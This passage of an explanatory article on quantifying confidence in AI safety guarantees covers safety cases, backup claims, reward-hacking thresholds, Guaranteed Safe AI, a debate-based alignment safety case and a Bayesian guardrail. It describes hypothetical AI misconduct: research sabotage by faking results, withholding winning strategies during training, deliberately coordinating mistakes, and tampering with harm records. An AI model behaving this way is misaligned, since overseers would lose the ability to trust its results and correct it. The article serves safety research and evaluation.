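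Confidence falls further when an argument has several parts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that an AI system can't help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold, so they needed 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the conclusion. They found it hard to put credible numbers on such judgements, but even rough numbers can show which term of the formula dominates.

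Experience can reduce the doubt. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 0.05% of demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculated the highest probability, consistent with this belief, that the system will fail on the next demand.

| Demands so far, all without failure | Upper limit for the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% |

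The limit falls quickly because a very bad system would soon fail. A system that failed on 10% of demands would get through 50 without a failure only 0.5% of the time. But the limit never falls below 0.05%, because the expert has expressed no belief about smaller values.

Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that past demands are representative of future ones and that someone recognises every failure. Reward-seeking systems can violate the first assumption, and subtle harms can violate the second.

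### Backup claims

A second argument can limit the harm if the main one is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example in which 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 10⁻³. If another argument showed that even the bad models have a probability of at most 10⁻⁴, the risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵. Strigini calls this a "backup claim".

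A quantilizer can supply a backup for an AI system, because its limit on accidents doesn't depend on the evaluator. Suppose that in the opening example it limits the probability of harm to 0.01% when the main assumption fails. If the backup has a 1% chance of failing too, and the probability of harm is then 10% as before, the total probability of harm is about 0.006% instead of 0.5%.

This works only if the two arguments tend to fail for different reasons. If both relied on the same human checkers, the backup might fail in half the cases where the main assumption failed, and the total would be about 0.25%.

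Repeating one test has the same weakness, because a defect in the test can affect every run. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that even low rates of such systemic failure make high confidence very hard to reach. They calculated that some analyses of numerical tests used in cryptography understate the rate of missed failures by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

### Gentle and abrupt failure

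The harm from a false assumption also depends on how quickly losses grow once the evaluator's error passes the margin. In the 2ε argument, the limit on the loss rises only from 0.10 to 0.12 if the error is 0.06 instead of 0.05. The actual loss can still jump, because a little extra error can change which behaviour scores higher and is therefore selected.

The earlier example of training with a KL penalty shows such a jump. Ordinary outputs are worth 0.6, and before training, one output in 10,000 is an exploit worth 0.2. The table uses the strongest optimisation from that example (β = 60) and varies only how much the evaluator overrates the exploit.

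| Overrating of the exploit | Share of exploits after training | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.00002% | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.01% | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 4% | 0.58 |
| 0.55 | 45% | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 94% | 0.22 |

Failure can also be abrupt when harm requires a certain number of mistakes, or when a mistake disables the means of correction, such as retraining or an off switch.

Developers can test for this by adding errors to the evaluator on purpose:

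1. Choose a setting in which the true value is known, such as a simulator, or in which a larger reward model can stand in for it, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.
2. Add random noise to the evaluator's scores. In separate runs, add a bonus for a known exploit instead.
3. Repeat the selection or training with errors from zero to several times the margin.
4. Plot the true loss against the size of the error and look for a jump.

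The test should use at least as much optimisation as the real system will undergo. With β = 20, an error of 0.60 leaves the share of exploits at only 0.5%. A smooth curve is reassuring only about the kinds of error the developers added, because another exploit might become dominant at a different point.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Much of the disagreement about Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines, is about how likely the assumptions are to hold. The approaches have three components:

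- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The paper argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. It therefore proposes requiring developers to demonstrate the safety of systems that exceed some level of risk. Supporters add that testing is inadequate against an adversary who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

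Critics object that a proof is about symbols, so a safety guarantee depends mostly on assumptions about the physical world. For example, engineers verified the logic of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. Their proof covered every permitted input, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

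The critics consider biology much harder still. Proving that a machine will never synthesise harmful DNA would require a model of what any sequence could do to a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Even with a perfect model, developers would need detailed data about the body's initial state, and inspectors would have to confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof.

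Supporters respond that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. They point out that physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has tested models and design rules. The proposal also includes monitoring, so that the system shuts down or hands over to a trusted backup if observations stop matching the world model. Some supporters predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it now does.

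Better theorem proving doesn't answer the main objection, because a prover takes the world model as given. Some engineers who favour formal proof accept proofs that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but regard the larger ambitions as unrealistic.

Both sides can be right about different systems. A robot's stopping distance depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, so a proof about it can be worth a lot. For DNA, developers could prove that the control software rejects every sequence on a list of known dangers. The assumption behind that proof is much more likely to be true, but the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Barrett and colleagues describe the same trade-off for safety cases in general, where a stronger claim usually deserves less confidence.

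### A safety case based on debate

In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where they plan to use it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. Developers train the agent through debates between two AI systems. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a model of human judgement helps to decide who wins. The argument rests on four claims:

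1. Training has reached a point at which neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
2. At that point, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below ε.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

If each claim had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would hold only 81% of the time.

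Support for the first claim has a major gap. A model might avoid a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, for example by withholding a good counterargument to keep people from learning it. Developers would need "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up high rewards in this way. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for getting such guarantees, but say that nobody yet knows how to do it.

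The second claim requires that human judgements have no large systematic errors, since random errors should average out in training. It also requires stability, so that small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer. If stability fails for some question, the proposed protocol returns no answer, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

In the fourth claim, the agent works in an isolated data centre that developers reset after each run. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and Z is 10. The table compares independent mistakes with mistakes that may be concentrated in a few runs.

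| Error rate | Average mistakes per run | Chance of at least 10, if independent | Highest possible chance, if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 10 | 54% | 100% |

The last column follows from the average number of mistakes per run. If a share s of runs contain at least Z mistakes, the average is at least s × Z, so s is at most the average divided by Z. This is the safer column to use because Buhl and colleagues allow for an agent that deliberately coordinates its mistakes.

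They also give a version of the argument without a threshold, for the low-stakes setting. In this version, the total loss includes a term proportional to the error rate, so it rises gradually as the error rate increases. They conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques", but it shows which missing evidence matters most.

### Prior weight in place of an accurate evaluator

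In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a prior probability, assigned before any data is collected, and a posterior probability, updated on the data. Each also predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. No single prediction has to be accurate, but the true theory must be among the candidates, with a prior above zero.

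The simplest bound for data from a changing environment takes three steps:

1. On average, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises as data arrive. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior.
2. The true theory's posterior times its harm probability can't exceed the largest such product among all the theories.
3. Dividing by the true theory's posterior gives: true harm probability ≤ largest product / (δ × prior of the true theory).

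If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, the divisor is 0.0005. If a theory with a posterior of 10% predicts a 1% chance of harm, the product is at least 0.001 and the bound is at least 2, which is vacuous.

A stricter selection of theories gives a better bound. The guardrail keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in this set permanently with probability at least 1 − δ. The true harm probability is then at most the highest one given by any theory in the set. If the true theory's prior is ten times smaller, α must be ten times smaller too, so the guardrail keeps more theories and becomes more cautious.

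Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that exploded if a reward was too high. The agent considered 1,024 reward rules equally likely, one of which was correct, so for δ = 5%, α must be below about 0.00005. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward, while with a large α it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail given the correct rule did badly when it allowed a 10% risk per action, since taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

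The method also addresses errors in recording harm. One theory may predict actual harm and another only recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish between the two theories, and a small enough α will probably keep both in the set. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory of actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

In practice, a neural network would have to approximate these probabilities, because there are too many theories for an exact calculation. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the network's estimates. Until someone answers this, the guarantee also depends on the network being an accurate evaluator.

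### What to report beside the theorem

A paper or safety case should give readers the numbers they need to judge its guarantee. The table shows what to report, with an invented example of a filter that screens an agent's actions.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of error | The average rate at which the filter passes harmful actions, with no claim about the worst case |
| Measured value and distribution | No failures in 30,000 actions from the reference policy, so at most 0.01% with 95% confidence |
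| Measurement after optimisation | Two failures in 30,000 actions from the trained policy, so at most 0.021% |
| Horizon | 1,000 actions before people review the system |
| Bound with the numbers put in | At most a 21% chance of one or more harmful actions |
| Doubt about the assumption | A 5% chance that checkers can't recognise some kind of harm, which raises the total to about 25% if harm is then certain |

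Any backup claim belongs in the last row. The 5% will usually be a judgement, but a record of past claims could inform it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) recommends that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. AI developers could record how often an evaluator's error exceeded its stated margin after training.

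These entries need updating whenever the system, the evaluator or the use changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for focusing on justifying a system once it is built, whereas established safety engineering uses safety cases to manage hazards throughout the system's life. In the example, retraining the agent would make the 0.021% out of date, and developers would have to check a new sample before relying on the 21%.
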